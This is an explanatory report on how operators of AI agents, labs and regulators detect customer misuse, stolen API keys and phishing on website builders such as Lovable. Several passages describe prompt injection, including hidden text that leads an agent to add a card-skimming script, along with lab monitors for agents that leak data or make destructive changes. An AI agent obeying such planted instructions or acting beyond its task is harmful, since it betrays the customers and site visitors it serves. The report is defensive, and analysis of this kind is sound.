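# Can businesses that run AI agents be trained to spot misuse in progress?

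## Who runs AI agents for customers, and what counts as misuse in progress?

An AI agent is an AI model that carries out tasks in several steps by using tools such as a browser, code or a payment system. Many people who use agents get them from an operator, a business that pays for access to another company's model, builds a product around it and runs the agent for its own customers. The company that trains the model and sells access to it is the lab, and the customer who gives the agent its tasks is the end user.

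Some end users give agents harmful tasks, and some outsiders try to take over agents. Operators have more direct contact with customers than labs do, so their staff might notice such misuse as it happens. Awareness training, which teaches staff the warning signs of a threat and how to respond, might help them notice more of it. Hardly anyone has tested this on operators. Most of the evidence on awareness training comes from offices, banks and transport, and how well it applies to operators depends on who would be watching for misuse and what they would be looking for.

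### The chain from lab to end user

Lovable, a Swedish company, runs an AI agent that builds websites and apps for its customers. A customer describes the site or app in plain words, the agent plans it and writes the code, and Lovable hosts the result. According to Anthropic's customer story *Lovable helps anyone create software 20x faster with Claude*, the product runs on Claude, Anthropic's family of AI models. A main agent reasons about the build and hands smaller jobs to helper agents. People have started more than 50 million projects with Lovable, and the company added a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, in September 2026, according to its *Blog*. In this example, Anthropic is the lab, Lovable is the operator, and the customer is the end user.

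*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) describes another party, the recipient, who is affected by what the AI did but had no part in producing those effects. For Lovable, a recipient is anyone who visits a site its agent built. If the site is a fake bank login, the recipient loses money.

The names for these parties vary. *Claude's Constitution*, in which Askell and Carlsmith set out how Anthropic wants its models to behave, also uses "operators" and "users". The EU's AI Act instead distinguishes model providers, system providers and deployers, as *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) explains. Security analysts often use "operator" to mean the person carrying out an attack.

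Each party sees a different part of what happens, and Reed and colleagues conclude that no one in the chain sees all of it. The operator controls the prompts, tools and surrounding infrastructure, while every call to the model passes through the lab and is logged against an account, as *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) points out. Anthropic, for example, can see the requests from Lovable's account, but Lovable can see who the customer is, how they paid, what the finished site looks like and who has complained about it.

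Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) reached much the same view in *The 2025 AI Agent Index* after documenting 30 widely used agents. Some of these products let a business assemble its own agent from templates. In those cases, the platform cannot foresee every use, and the business cannot inspect the underlying model. They also found that nearly all 30 agents depend on the GPT, Claude or Gemini model families, so a few labs supply the models for a great many operators. The labs' rules can also apply to operators' customers. Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, for example, covers the end users of products that contain Claude, though what an operator must do about a breach is a separate matter.

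### Who at an operator would notice?

At a well-staffed operator, a few groups of employees could spot misuse. Support staff read complaints, and engineers look at errors, traffic and bills. Fraud or abuse analysts, if the company has any, look for misuse as their job.

Even then, there are very few people to check for misuse. The Next Web's *Lovable hit $500 million in revenue with 146 employees* reports roughly a million new projects a week on Lovable; the headcount dates from early 2026. If all 146 employees did nothing but inspect new projects for forty hours a week, each project would get about 21 seconds.

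So software does most of the checking. A program that checks an agent's inputs, outputs or actions for signs of harm is usually called a monitor, and it is often an AI model itself. Writing for Lovable, Andriushchenko (2025) reported in *Lovable is where vibe coding meets security* that the company's automated system blocked about 1,000 projects a day for breaking its rules, and that its support and safety team had taken down more than 300 sites in the previous two weeks. Lovable also gets reports from outsiders. The security firm Proofpoint sent it a batch of malicious sites, some of which belonged to a cluster Lovable's team had already found and some of which were new to the team.

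A person at Lovable who catches misuse is therefore often reviewing something that a program or an outside firm has already flagged. Training that person largely means teaching them to judge a queue of alerts, which is a different skill from noticing something odd during ordinary work, the skill most awareness courses try to teach.

Lovable is one of the better cases. Reed and colleagues observe that the businesses in the middle of the chain are often smaller and less technically capable than the labs. Of the 30 agents that Staufer and colleagues documented, 12 offered no usage monitoring, or only a notice when a user reached the rate limit. Their study relied on public documents, so some of these companies may monitor more than they disclose. But these are prominent products, mostly from large firms. A three-person startup that has put an agent on its website probably has no abuse analyst,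 and quite possibly nobody who reads the logs, so misuse there would probably go unnoticed.

### Four kinds of misuse

**A customer misuses the agent.** This is the case most people think of first, and it has happened often on website builders. TechRadar's *Top AI website builder Lovable hit in worrying cyberattack* reports that Proofpoint found "tens of thousands" of Lovable web addresses in malicious campaigns since February 2025. Many led to phishing pages, which imitate a trusted site to trick visitors into typing their passwords. Proofpoint's researchers built a fake site on Lovable themselves and encountered no guardrails. Okta, which sells login software, saw the same misuse on v0, a rival builder from Vercel. Vercel's infrastructure hosted the copied logos as well as the pages, so Vercel had the evidence.

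Some cases are borderline. *Demystifying Real-world LLM Service Freeloading* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that used the customer-support chatbot of the restaurant chain Chipotle to write software for free. The paper also identifies 513 open-source projects that repackage free AI access in ways the provider had not allowed, 93% of them created in 2026. Using the chatbot this way counts as misuse only if running up a company's bill counts as harm. The example is still useful because a restaurant's support chatbot has no reason to write software, so this kind of use is easy to spot.

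**Someone uses the operator's stolen keys.** An access key is a secret code that the operator's software sends with each request so that the lab knows whose account to charge. Thieves want these keys because they get free computing power and the lab's logs record their activity under someone else's account. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes criminals who stole AI keys from software vendors and used one of the keys to run attacks for about three weeks, including a break-in at a French retail chain. In another case, a lone activist collected exposed keys and rotated among them so that the attack traffic blended in with the rightful owners' traffic.

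If such a key had belonged to a website builder, the thief's requests would not have gone through its site, support desk or customer accounts. They would have left traces only in the usage log and on the invoice.

**An outsider plants instructions that the agent obeys.** Agents read web pages, emails and files, and can treat text hidden in them as instructions. Security researchers call this prompt injection. For example, a customer might ask a website builder to modernise an old shop page in which someone has hidden an instruction to add a script that copies visitors' card numbers. The customer has done nothing wrong and may never find out. The cases can also overlap. Anthropic reports that one attacker used planted instructions to get access keys from an AI vendor's automated test environment. The attacker promptly began using the keys, then tried similar techniques on about thirty AI companies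 in about four days.

**The operator is the abuser.** Anthropic (2025) lists a romance scam bot that ran on AI models. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic says its chatbot Claude used in extortion, fraud schemes* adds that criminals offered it for sale on the messaging app Telegram, and that it manipulated victims' emotions in several languages to get money from them. Whoever ran the bot was technically an operator, since they used a model to provide a service to paying customers, who were fraudsters.

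Training cannot help when the operator is a willing party to the misuse, or when an employee abuses the agent on the side. Catching them falls mainly to the lab, which has the account's logs. The case for training rests on dishonest customers, stolen keys and planted instructions, where the operator would want to stop the misuse if it knew about it.

### Before, during and after

Misuse in progress is harmful use of an agent that has begun but can still be stopped before all the harm is done. A website builder can act before that stage. Lovable, for example, uses software from the security firm Guardio that, according to CTech, scans every new site as the agent generates it, so Lovable can block a harmful site before anyone visits. A website builder can also act later, by banning the customer and helping the victims after their passwords have been stolen.

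Some cases are harder to classify. TechRadar also mentions daily scans of sites that are already live. A phishing page could collect passwords for most of a day before such a scan reached it, and removing it would then protect only later visitors. Lovable took down one phishing cluster of hundreds of web domains in the same week that Proofpoint reported its findings. The takedown still counts as stopping misuse in progress, though it came rather late.

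The time available to catch misuse in progress varies widely. The stolen key that Anthropic described worked for about three weeks, long enough for someone to question an odd invoice. In another intrusion from the same set of cases, the attacker went from one stolen developer token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in roughly three hours.

For someone at an operator to stop misuse inside that window, a sign of it must appear somewhere staff can look, and that person must recognise it and act in time. Acting takes both authority and the means to do so. Staufer and colleagues found that on some business platforms the only choice is to stop every agent or withdraw the whole product, and an employee who only suspects misuse will hesitate to do either.

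A hypothetical example shows why the steps need to be considered separately. Suppose that out of 100 cases of misuse, 60 leave a sign that staff could see, staff recognise half of those, and they act in time on half of the ones they recognise. They stop 15 cases. If training taught staff to recognise every visible sign, they would stop 30, but the training would not help with the 40 cases that left no visible sign.

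### How to score a watcher

Four measures describe how well a person or a monitor picks out misuse. A shop guard's work illustrates them. A thousand people leave a shop in a day, and ten of them have stolen something. The guard stops eight of the thieves and fifty honest customers.

The hit rate is the share of real cases that the watcher flags. The guard stopped eight of the ten thieves, so the hit rate is 80%. The false alarm rate is the share of harmless cases that the watcher flags. The guard also stopped 50 of the 990 honest customers, so the false alarm rate is about 5%. The base rate is how common the problem is, here ten thieves in a thousand people, or 1%. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are real. Eight of the 58 people the guard stopped were thieves, so precision is about 14%.

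A store guard who catches 80% of thieves can still stop mostly innocent people, because thieves are rare. Misuse of an agent may well be rarer than shoplifting.

Operators seldom publish enough to calculate these numbers. Andriushchenko's figure of about 1,000 blocked projects a day isn't enough to calculate any of the four, so it doesn't show how good the monitor is. It comes without a count of the harmful projects that got through, which is needed to calculate the hit rate, or of the harmless projects that were blocked, which is needed to calculate precision.

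## What do labs and laws now ask operators to do about misuse?

An operator is responsible for what its customers do with its agent, but few rules require it to monitor them. The big labs ban misuse, monitor for it themselves and warn operators when they find something. They also recommend precautions but don't require them. European law adds some duties, mostly for businesses that use AI to help decide matters such as who gets a job or a loan. The new American state laws on advanced AI apply to the labs rather than to operators.

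### Bans, and a few duties to watch

Anthropic's *Using Agents According to Our Usage Policy* prohibits using agents to create websites that mimic legitimate ones, so a customer who gets a website builder to make the fake bank login page described earlier has clearly broken the rules. Anthropic also makes businesses responsible for ensuring that the agents they build or deploy comply with its policy, including whatever those agents do through browsers and other tools, but it lets the businesses decide how. Nothing in the policy requires an operator to read logs, review flagged conversations or follow up complaints.

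OpenAI's contract works much the same way. The May 2025 version of its Services Agreement makes a business responsible for everything that happens under its account, including what end users do through the business's application. OpenAI (2026) kept that clause in the copy that the US government's purchasing agency approved in April. The business must also cover OpenAI's costs if someone sues over the application, and OpenAI can ask it to suspend an end user who breaks the rules. These terms give an operator good reasons to worry about misuse, but they don't require it to look for misuse.

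The nearest thing to a reporting duty concerns break-ins, such as the use of a stolen key. The operator must promptly tell OpenAI if it "becomes aware" of unauthorised access to its account, but an operator that never checks its usage log may never become aware. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) are stricter about intellectual property. A business loses OpenAI's protection against infringement claims if it "knew or should have known" that the model's output was infringing. The reporting duty doesn't extend to what the operator should have known. The agreement does forbid a business to "permit" its end users to break the rules, and a lawyer could argue that ignoring obvious abuse amounts to permitting it, but that is a weak substitute for a plain instruction to check.

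Both labs do require human review in some settings. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) forbid businesses to automate high-stakes actions in areas such as housing and credit without human review. Anthropic requires a qualified person to review medical advice or hiring recommendations before anyone relies on them, and someone must be able to watch and stop an agent that controls dangerous machinery. A reviewer might notice a fraudulent loan application, but their main job is to catch the AI's mistakes, and a website builder usually has no such reviewer.

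Anthropic requires organisations that serve minors to follow extra guidelines. In a 2024 copy of those guidelines, Anthropic told them to expect periodic audits. If an organisation had a high rate of violations and had not adopted the recommended safeguards, Anthropic could ask it to adopt them.

Google's approach looks similar. The December 2024 version of its Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy lists things people may not do with its models. In 2025, its rules for developers who build on Gemini provided for Google to keep prompts and answers for 55 days and check them for abuse, so Google too took on the monitoring.

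OpenAI once required developers to submit their applications for review, according to the change log in its usage policies. In November 2022 it stopped requiring them to register applications and relied on monitoring for violations instead. It now requires prior approval for services that give third parties direct access to its models. A website builder that only uses a model to power its own product doesn't need approval.

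### What the labs recommend

The labs advise operators to do more than their rules require. In a help page for new operators, *I'm planning to launch a product using the Claude API*, Anthropic admits that its safety features can fail and calls committed partners "a second line of defense". (An API is the connection an operator's software uses to send requests to a model.)

Anthropic's *API Safeguards Tools* sorts its advice into levels. At the basic level, an operator stores an ID with every request so it can find harmful content later, considers making customers sign up for an account, and warns or suspends people who repeatedly break the rules. At a higher level, the operator can limit customers to a fixed set of prompts. Human review of flagged prompts comes only at the most thorough level, where staff also restrict customers with high violation rates.

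OpenAI's *Safety best practices* similarly suggests that operators attack their own products to find weaknesses, and have customers log in, perhaps with a credit card to make fake accounts harder to open. It also recommends giving customers an easy way to report problems and having a person monitor the reports. For a website builder, reporting may matter most, because a complaint from someone who has just typed their password into a fake bank page is very strong evidence of misuse.

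An operator that did all this would probably catch far more misuse than one that did none of it. But doing it costs money, so a small company whose customers have caused no trouble so far may well put it off.

### Does any lab require or offer training?

In their usage policies, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic asks operators to train anyone to recognise misuse. Anthropic requires reviewers for high-risk advice, but they need training or experience only in their own field, such as medicine for a doctor who reviews a diagnosis.

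OpenAI offers free lessons through OpenAI Academy, its learning hub for people who use its products, and can share an employee's progress and completion with the employer. So it already has much of what it would need to run a course on misuse. However, the responsible-use tips it publishes there are for people starting to use ChatGPT at work. OpenAI warns them that the model can be wrong and tells them to follow their company's rules, but it doesn't explain how a fraudster, for example, uses a website builder.

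### How an OpenAI warning reaches an operator

Since operators have few duties to look for misuse themselves, many may first hear of it from the lab. OpenAI describes how this works in its guide to the safety checks it introduced with GPT-5:

1. OpenAI's software classifies requests by risk.
2. If an operator's account repeatedly reaches a high level of risk, OpenAI returns an error and emails a warning.
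3. The operator gets a set time, usually seven days, to stop the requests.
4. If they continue after that, OpenAI ends the operator's access to the model.

For a website builder, the last step could stop the product from working for every customer because of what one of them did. To avoid this, OpenAI uses a safety identifier, a stable code that the operator sends with each request. The operator makes the code by hashing the customer's email address or account number, which means running it through a formula that always gives the same result for the same input and is hard to reverse. OpenAI can then see that one code keeps appearing in dangerous requests without learning whose it is, and the operator can match the code to an account.

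Once OpenAI has a person's code, it can hold back their answers while it runs extra checks, or block them completely. OpenAI says it currently has no way to unblock an individual code, so a customer blocked by mistake would need a new identity on the service. Dishonest customers will also try to get one, so OpenAI tells operators to stop blocked customers from opening new accounts. The codes don't carry over between OpenAI's APIs, so the operator has to send the same code separately in each.

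OpenAI recommends safety identifiers but doesn't require them. However, under its *Cybersecurity checks*, which apply to its models with the strongest hacking abilities, OpenAI can suspend an entire organisation for suspicious activity if the organisation sends no identifiers. If it does send them, OpenAI can suspend only the person responsible, after human review and warnings. A business that believes OpenAI has made a mistake can appeal before the seven-day suspension ends.

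Identifiers help much less when a key is stolen. A thief who sends requests straight to OpenAI can leave the identifier out or make one up, so OpenAI may have no real customer to block. The operator's best response is then to cancel the key, which OpenAI advises doing promptly.

Seven days is a long time for some kinds of misuse. The intruder who took over a victim's cloud systems in roughly three hours would have finished on the first day. But an operator can act before the deadline. An alert employee who reads the warning on the day it arrives, understands it and can suspend a customer can stop the misuse that day. Without safety identifiers, the employee would first have to work out which customer the warning was about, and a large website builder has an enormous number of customers.

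The warnings also cover only some kinds of misuse. OpenAI says it may currently restrict identifiers over risky biological or chemical activity, and it has the separate checks for hacking. A fake bank page is mainly a tool for fraud, so a website builder may not get a warning about one. OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* also explains that a notice that a request is going through an extra check doesn't by itself mean that anyone broke the rules.

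Anthropic has similar powers but sets out no timetable in its policy. It may warn, slow down, suspend or cut off a business that it suspects of a violation. Sending it user IDs is optional too, and it asks operators to hash them. According to Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude*, the company runs several AI monitors at once, each for a particular kind of harm, and can change how Claude responds during a conversation. If this prevents the harm, the operator might never learn that a customer had attempted it.

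### Alerts about customers and alerts about agents

OpenAI can also send alerts directly to an operator's software, including warnings and deactivation notices tied to an end user's safety identifier. The operator can route these to its investigation or support team, so a warning about one customer could automatically open a case for an abuse analyst.

Other alerts are about the agent's own behaviour. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* describes a monitor that checks whether an agent is interpreting its instructions properly when it handles sensitive data or makes destructive changes. These alerts don't mean that a customer has done anything wrong, and they may miss a customer who has. For example, an agent that builds a fake bank page at a fraudster's request has followed its instructions, so the monitor may not raise an alert.

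This monitor could be more useful against planted instructions. Suppose an email contains hidden instructions to send a customer's files to a stranger, and an agent follows them. The monitor looks for this kind of event, in which sensitive data leaves without the customer having asked for it. OpenAI's description doesn't mention planted instructions, so it's unclear how often the monitor would catch them.

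The alerts contain very little. OpenAI sends the operator's server a message with an ID for the alert, and the operator's software uses the ID to fetch the full record. OpenAI's *Retrieve a safety alert* lists nine fields in that record, most of them reference numbers, labels or times. One field gives a category: possible unintended data transfer, data access, destructive activity, or "other". Another gives a reason, but it only restates the category. In OpenAI's sample record, the reason is "Potentially unintended data access."

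Someone has to look up the request in the operator's own records to find out what the agent did. An operator that keeps no records learns only that something may have gone wrong. Whoever handles these alerts must also be able to read an agent's log, which takes more technical knowledge than recognising a suspicious email.

The alert can also come too late, because the monitor doesn't check each action before the agent takes it. The agent may already have sent the files or deleted the data. One field in the record shows whether OpenAI registered a block, but a registered block doesn't confirm that the agent stopped. Some requests produce alerts but no automatic stop, and the monitor doesn't cover requests sent through Chat Completions, one of OpenAI's APIs. OpenAI's *Why was my chat paused or ended as a precaution?* ties the system to its Astra models, so operators using other models may not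 have this protection.

### What zero data retention changes

Many businesses don't want a lab to keep their data. Under zero data retention, the lab doesn't store prompts or answers once it has processed a request. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI previews privacy-focused system for detecting AI misuse*, OpenAI may still keep images for review and reporting if its systems flag them as possible child sexual abuse material.

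The drawback is that some misuse is visible only across many requests. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of an attacker who sends hundreds of slight variations of the same prompt in the hope that one gets past the safeguards. Any one of them might look like a clumsy question. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) acknowledges that its existing checks for these businesses examine each interaction separately.

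Under zero data retention, the reason field in OpenAI's alerts can be empty, but the operator loses almost nothing because the field only restates the category. When OpenAI stops an agent's conversation, it can't explain in detail what it found. For hacking, it also blocks individual suspicious requests, in addition to the suspensions it uses for everyone else.

In August 2026, OpenAI previewed Private Safety Processing, a system designed to look for patterns across related interactions without OpenAI keeping the data or its staff seeing the content. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reports that OpenAI would receive only a narrowly defined safety signal. OpenAI planned to begin introducing the system in September.

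In June 2026 Anthropic began to require 30 days' data retention for its most capable models, on every platform that offers them. Willing (2026) reports in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* that many companies in regulated industries found this hard to accept, and that Microsoft restricted its own staff's use of the models. In September Anthropic announced an alternative and offered some businesses zero data retention until the alternative was ready.

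That article's headline is overstated, because the 30-day rule is still the default. According to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, the rule applies to Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic added to its list in November. The temporary exemption is for eligible businesses' internal applications, though some companies with products built on Claude can extend it to their business customers by agreement with Anthropic. Outside these exceptions, a public website builder running on Fable 5.2 should expect Anthropic to keep its requests for at least 30 days.

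The alternative matters more here because it gives client businesses' employees a real part in detecting misuse. Under the plan in Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, a business can store the data in its own cloud account. Anthropic's software scans recent activity for serious misuse, including attempts to develop cyberattacks and signs of stolen keys. It sends flags directly to the business, whose staff decide what to do, and nobody at Anthropic has to review them. In *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*, Help Net Security told security teams at regulated firms that "the alert queue is now yours to staff".

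Anthropic argues that a human reviewer still helps by confirming real misuse and clearing false alarms. It also describes the clients' teams as "already trained and cleared for that work", but there it is referring to handling sensitive information such as privileged legal documents. People who do that well may have no practice at telling the use of a stolen key from heavy legitimate use. The announcement has no figures on how well such reviewers judge the flags.

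The plan also suits some businesses much better than others. A startup with nobody to read the flags would gain little from it. Anthropic designed it with more than 100 companies, including the largest American banks, which already employ people to review security alerts. Some of the companies that praised it sell their own agents, such as Cognition, which makes AI software engineers.

Zero data retention limits only what the lab keeps, so an operator can still store its own logs. If the lab stores nothing, those logs may be the only record of what a customer asked an agent to do.

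### What the law adds

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, puts duties on businesses that supply AI systems (providers) and businesses that use them in their work (deployers). An operator can be either or both. A company that sells a website-building agent under its own name is probably a provider. A shop that puts a ready-made support agent on its site is a deployer.

Deployers' most specific duties apply to high-risk systems, which include many used in hiring, credit and education. Under Article 26 of the EU AI Act, they must assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. They must also monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months, and suspend its use and report the problem if they have reason to think it poses a serious risk.

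These duties can indirectly help catch misuse. For example, a job applicant might hide text in a CV telling a recruitment agent to rank them first. A trained overseer might notice that the agent keeps ranking a weak candidate first, and Article 26 would be part of the reason the overseer was there. But the overseer's main job is to check that the system treats people properly, and most website builders and support agents aren't high-risk. The Act also defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse" more broadly than this report defines misuse, covering any predictable use outside a system's intended purpose, including honest mistakes.

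Article 4 comes closest to requiring awareness training, and it isn't limited to high-risk systems. In its 2024 wording, which began to apply in February 2025, providers and deployers had to do their best to ensure "a sufficient level of AI literacy" among staff who operate or use AI for them. The Act's definition of AI literacy includes awareness of the harm that AI can cause. A course on how customers abuse agents would count, but an employer could probably satisfy the article with only a course on how chatbots make things up. Banks, by contrast, have a specific legal duty to train staff about money laundering.

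In November 2025 the European Commission proposed loosening these rules in a package called the Digital Omnibus. The package would replace employers' AI literacy duty with a duty on governments and the Commission to encourage AI literacy. It would also delay the high-risk duties, due to apply from August 2026, until as late as December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit. Neither the 2024 literacy duty nor its proposed replacement mentioned spotting misuse by customers.

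In the United States, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 place their duties on large developers of frontier models, the most capable kind. California, for example, requires these companies to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report critical safety incidents. Its law defines a large frontier developer as one with annual revenue above $500 million. Lovable has reached about that revenue, but the law would treat it as a developer only if it also trained a frontier model, not if it just built a product on someone else's.

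## Which kinds of misuse can an operator see?

An operator's staff can only act on misuse that leaves a trace they can see. Operators know a lot about their own customers but very little about what those customers do elsewhere. Labs can compare customers across many operators, but they often don't know who is behind a request or what happens to the result.

### What each party knows

Suppose a new customer asks a website builder for a login page in a bank's colours. The operator can check the customer's identity, the stated purpose of the site, the chosen web address, the finished page and any complaints. It can also read the record of the agent's tool calls, which lists each time the agent ran code, opened a web page or used another tool.

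The lab receives the text that the operator's software sends to the model. Sometimes that text is enough to identify misuse, as when a customer says they want to steal passwords. But a request for a login page with a bank's logo could come from a thief or from the bank's own web designer. The operator can ask the customer to prove that they work for the bank, which the lab can't easily do because it has no direct relationship with the customer and may have only a code in place of a name.

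Some operators collect strong evidence of identity. Retell AI, which sells AI agents that make phone calls, requires customers to verify who they are before their agents can call anyone.

Labs have specialist investigators and far more cases to compare. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious hacking during one year. It recorded the attack techniques each account holder had used Claude for, and gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100. The median account used 16 techniques. The most dangerous attacker scored 100 and used 30 techniques, but dozens of medium-risk accounts each used about as many. That attacker stood out for building software that let Claude carry out successive stages of an attack with little human help.

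So the riskiest customers can look ordinary, even to specialists. The best single warning sign was a request for help moving from one computer to another inside a victim's network. The 54 accounts with such requests had an average score of 56, compared with 47 for all 832. The gap isn't huge, and the scores are Anthropic's own. An operator with only one such customer would have had nothing to compare that customer with.

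Labs also act on a large scale. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026, nearly eight times the 1.45 million it banned in the previous six months (Anthropic, 2026). The number of bans doesn't equal the number of dangerous people, because it includes people who used Claude from countries where the company doesn't offer it, and because one abuser can open thousands of accounts. People linked to the Chinese company Alibaba, for example, used one pool of nearly 5,000 fake accounts to copy Claude's abilities.

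Some of the bans were mistakes. Banned users filed 398,000 appeals in the first half of 2026, and Anthropic reversed 42,000 bans, or about one for every ten appeals. In the previous six months the figure was about one in thirty. These numbers aren't enough to calculate a false alarm rate, because some wrongly banned people never appeal and the company doesn't say how many harmless accounts it checked and left alone.

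A lab often can't see what happens to material made with its model after people release it. Anthropic says it can catch propaganda campaigns while people are still planning them and writing the posts, whereas a social media site usually notices only once the posts are circulating. Once they are, Anthropic has to rely on public reporting and other companies' data to learn what happened. It also needs tips, and it found one Russian propaganda operation in the Central African Republic because an outside research group had told it where to look.

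A case from the same report shows how much a lab can miss by reading conversations alone. A Chinese app studio ran more than 20 dating apps that it advertised as fully human, and used Claude to play over 4,700 invented people. In two weeks of April 2026, these characters talked to at least 25,000 users. The studio's instructions to Claude looked like those for an ordinary companion app, and no single exchange showed the deception or how the studio made money from it.

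In that case the studio was the abuser, so it would not have reported the misuse. But an honest operator whose customer did the same thing might have the adverts, profiles and payment records, and could notice that users were paying to talk to people who didn't exist.

### Six kinds of misuse from the operator's side

| Misuse | What the operator may see | Likely innocent explanation | Time before harm |
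|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing sites | A famous brand's login page at an unrelated address; a telling project name; complaints | A designer working for the brand; a student copying a site for practice; an authorised security test | Minutes or hours after the link goes out, with more victims until someone removes the page |
| Scams | Many similar conversations with strangers that turn to money; an agent told to deny being automated | Sales calls; debt collection; a firm calling on behalf of a client | Minutes for a phone call, weeks for a fake romance |
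| Bulk data theft | An agent exports far more records than its task needs, or sends them somewhere new | A backup; a move to new software; an audit | Often hours |
| Intrusion | Searches for passwords; repeated attempts to get into systems the customer doesn't seem to own | Authorised security testing; a coding agent trying to get round an error | Two or three hours in the fastest cases |
| Dangerous biology questions | Detailed questions about making a germ or toxin more harmful | Vaccine research; drug development; teaching | Usually weeks or longer, because laboratory work has to follow |
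| Stolen keys | A jump in the bill; many failed requests; requests that the operator's product would never make | A successful launch; a new feature; a bug that repeats requests | Minutes for the bill, hours or weeks for attacks on other people |

The times for phishing, scams and biology are rough estimates. Those for data theft and intrusion come from Anthropic, which describes a break-in at a business software company where attackers went from first access to bulk theft in only hours. In another case, attackers collected login tokens for more than 40 companies in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. A person who reads alerts once a day might have interrupted the 34-hour theft, but probably not the faster one.

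These attackers were mostly breaking into other people's systems, so the victims had evidence too. An operator would instead see a customer whose agent keeps trying to enter systems and copy what it finds. Operators whose agents only answer questions about restaurant menus would have little chance of seeing this and little reason to look for it.

Operators have the most time to spot misuse in biology, but the signs there are the hardest to judge. The knowledge needed to make a virus more dangerous can also help someone make a vaccine. Anthropic searched 30 days of activity linked to state institutions that it considers adversarial and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. In one of its case studies, a grant application worried investigators partly because of the research itself and partly because it would be done at a military institute.

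Anthropic concludes that a monitor can't reliably tell good intentions from bad ones in this field by reading requests, and that labs also need information about the account and the institution behind it. An operator that sells a research assistant to universities would have some of this information. Its support staff could check whether a customer works at a particular university, though few could tell whether the customer's questions made sense for a vaccine project.

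The operator may also be complicit in the misuse. In the grant case, the requests would normally have gone through a platform that served dozens of researchers, hid their location and used zero data retention to hide what the requests contained. Anthropic banned the accounts it found, but the people behind the platform returned within days.

### How people noticed the phishing on Lovable

Lovable's phishing problem is the best-documented case of misuse at an operator. The tens of thousands of malicious web addresses mentioned earlier are the number found in emails each month, according to Proofpoint's *Cybercriminals Abuse AI Website Creation App For Phishing*. A single site can have several addresses, so the number of sites may have been much smaller. In February 2025, criminals sent hundreds of thousands of messages with Lovable links to more than 5,000 organisations in a single campaign.

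In April, the security firm Guardio published a test of how readily popular AI agents would help with scams. Lovable did worst, according to news coverage collected in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1016*. In June, Proofpoint saw nearly 3,500 messages in a campaign that imitated the delivery company UPS, and nearly 10,000 in one that imitated a cryptocurrency lender. Lovable told Proofpoint that in July it introduced checks on prompts as customers write them and daily scans of published sites.

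About five months passed between the first large campaign Proofpoint described and the new checks. It's unclear when Lovable's own staff first noticed a problem. They found at least one group of phishing sites before Proofpoint reported it, which makes this one of the few public cases where an operator caught misuse before a security company reported it. Nobody has explained how they found the sites. A software alert, a complaint or an employee's hunch could have led them there.

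Some of the signs were obvious. The fake UPS site came from a project called "ups-flow-harvester", which anyone could copy and rebrand. An employee who read that name would probably have opened the project to check it. But employees would never have time to read most project names, and a criminal can easily choose a less suspicious one.

Other signs appeared only outside Lovable. Many of the Lovable pages that Proofpoint found showed visitors only a puzzle to prove they were human, then sent them to a fake login page hosted elsewhere. Someone who inspected only the Lovable page would have found no password form. Proofpoint could see the email, the first page and the final page, so it had a much better chance of recognising the whole fraud.

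An office-work agent called Kuse had a similar problem in April 2026. Trend Micro, another security company, found that attackers had used Kuse's file sharing to share a blurred document with a link to a fake Microsoft login page. By then, an employee at the targeted organisation had already entered their password. The agent itself may have played no part. Kuse's operator could perhaps have noticed that the document carried the name of a company the account holder didn't work for, but a genuine supplier might share a document like that too.

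Security firms can also compare rival operators. In a study of fake "prove you're human" pages, Trend Micro counted 52 on Vercel, 43 on Lovable and 3 on Netlify, another website host. Lovable's staff could have removed every such page on their own service and still seen only 43 of the 98. The counts don't show which company had the worst safeguards, because they aren't adjusted for how many sites each one hosts.

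Lovable takes outside reports by email. Its *Phishing/Fraud Report* asks for the fraudulent site's address and evidence such as screenshots. The company gives priority to active phishing and promises to act within 24 hours of confirming a violation. An employee who can confirm a report quickly could protect many people.

Guardio says its scans of Lovable's new sites prevent millions of harmful visits. But Guardio sells the scanner, and the figure doesn't measure how many harmful sites the scanner misses.

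### Loud and quiet thefts of keys

Thieves who want as much free computing as possible can be very easy to notice. Tom's Hardware's *Gemini API key thief racks up $82,314 in charges* describes a firm with three developers in Mexico that usually spent $180 a month on Google's Gemini models. According to one of the developers, a thief ran up $82,314 in 48 hours, about 450 times the usual monthly bill. Anyone who looked at the account would have known something was wrong, but they had to look within those two days to catch the theft in progress.

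Sometimes an operator has far less than two days to notice misuse. In *~$6,000 in unauthorized Gemini API charges from a Vite-built client bundle*, a developer describes an API key that had been almost unused since November 2025. In April 2026, someone used it to spend about $6,000 in 40 minutes. Google's automated systems suspended the project shortly afterwards, before the developer had acted.

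The owner can't always see the charges in time, either. A family tyre shop in Brazil got a bill of about $14,000, and *Unrestricted API key + AI Studio silently enabled Gemini* reports that the billing data took ten hours to appear. Checking the bill every hour wouldn't have helped much, but a spending limit might have, because it doesn't depend on anyone noticing the charges.

In a slower case, a thief used a key for about a month. The owner reports in *Unexpected Gemini API Billing Spike* that the thief made over a billion requests, 99% of which failed, and that the rest cost $6,909. The owner had time to notice the misuse but probably had no reason to check, because they had created the key during a training session and had no product running on it.

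All four stories come from the keys' owners, who wanted their money back. Some of these owners, like the tyre shop, weren't operators, but their stories still show what a key's owner can see when a thief doesn't try to hide.

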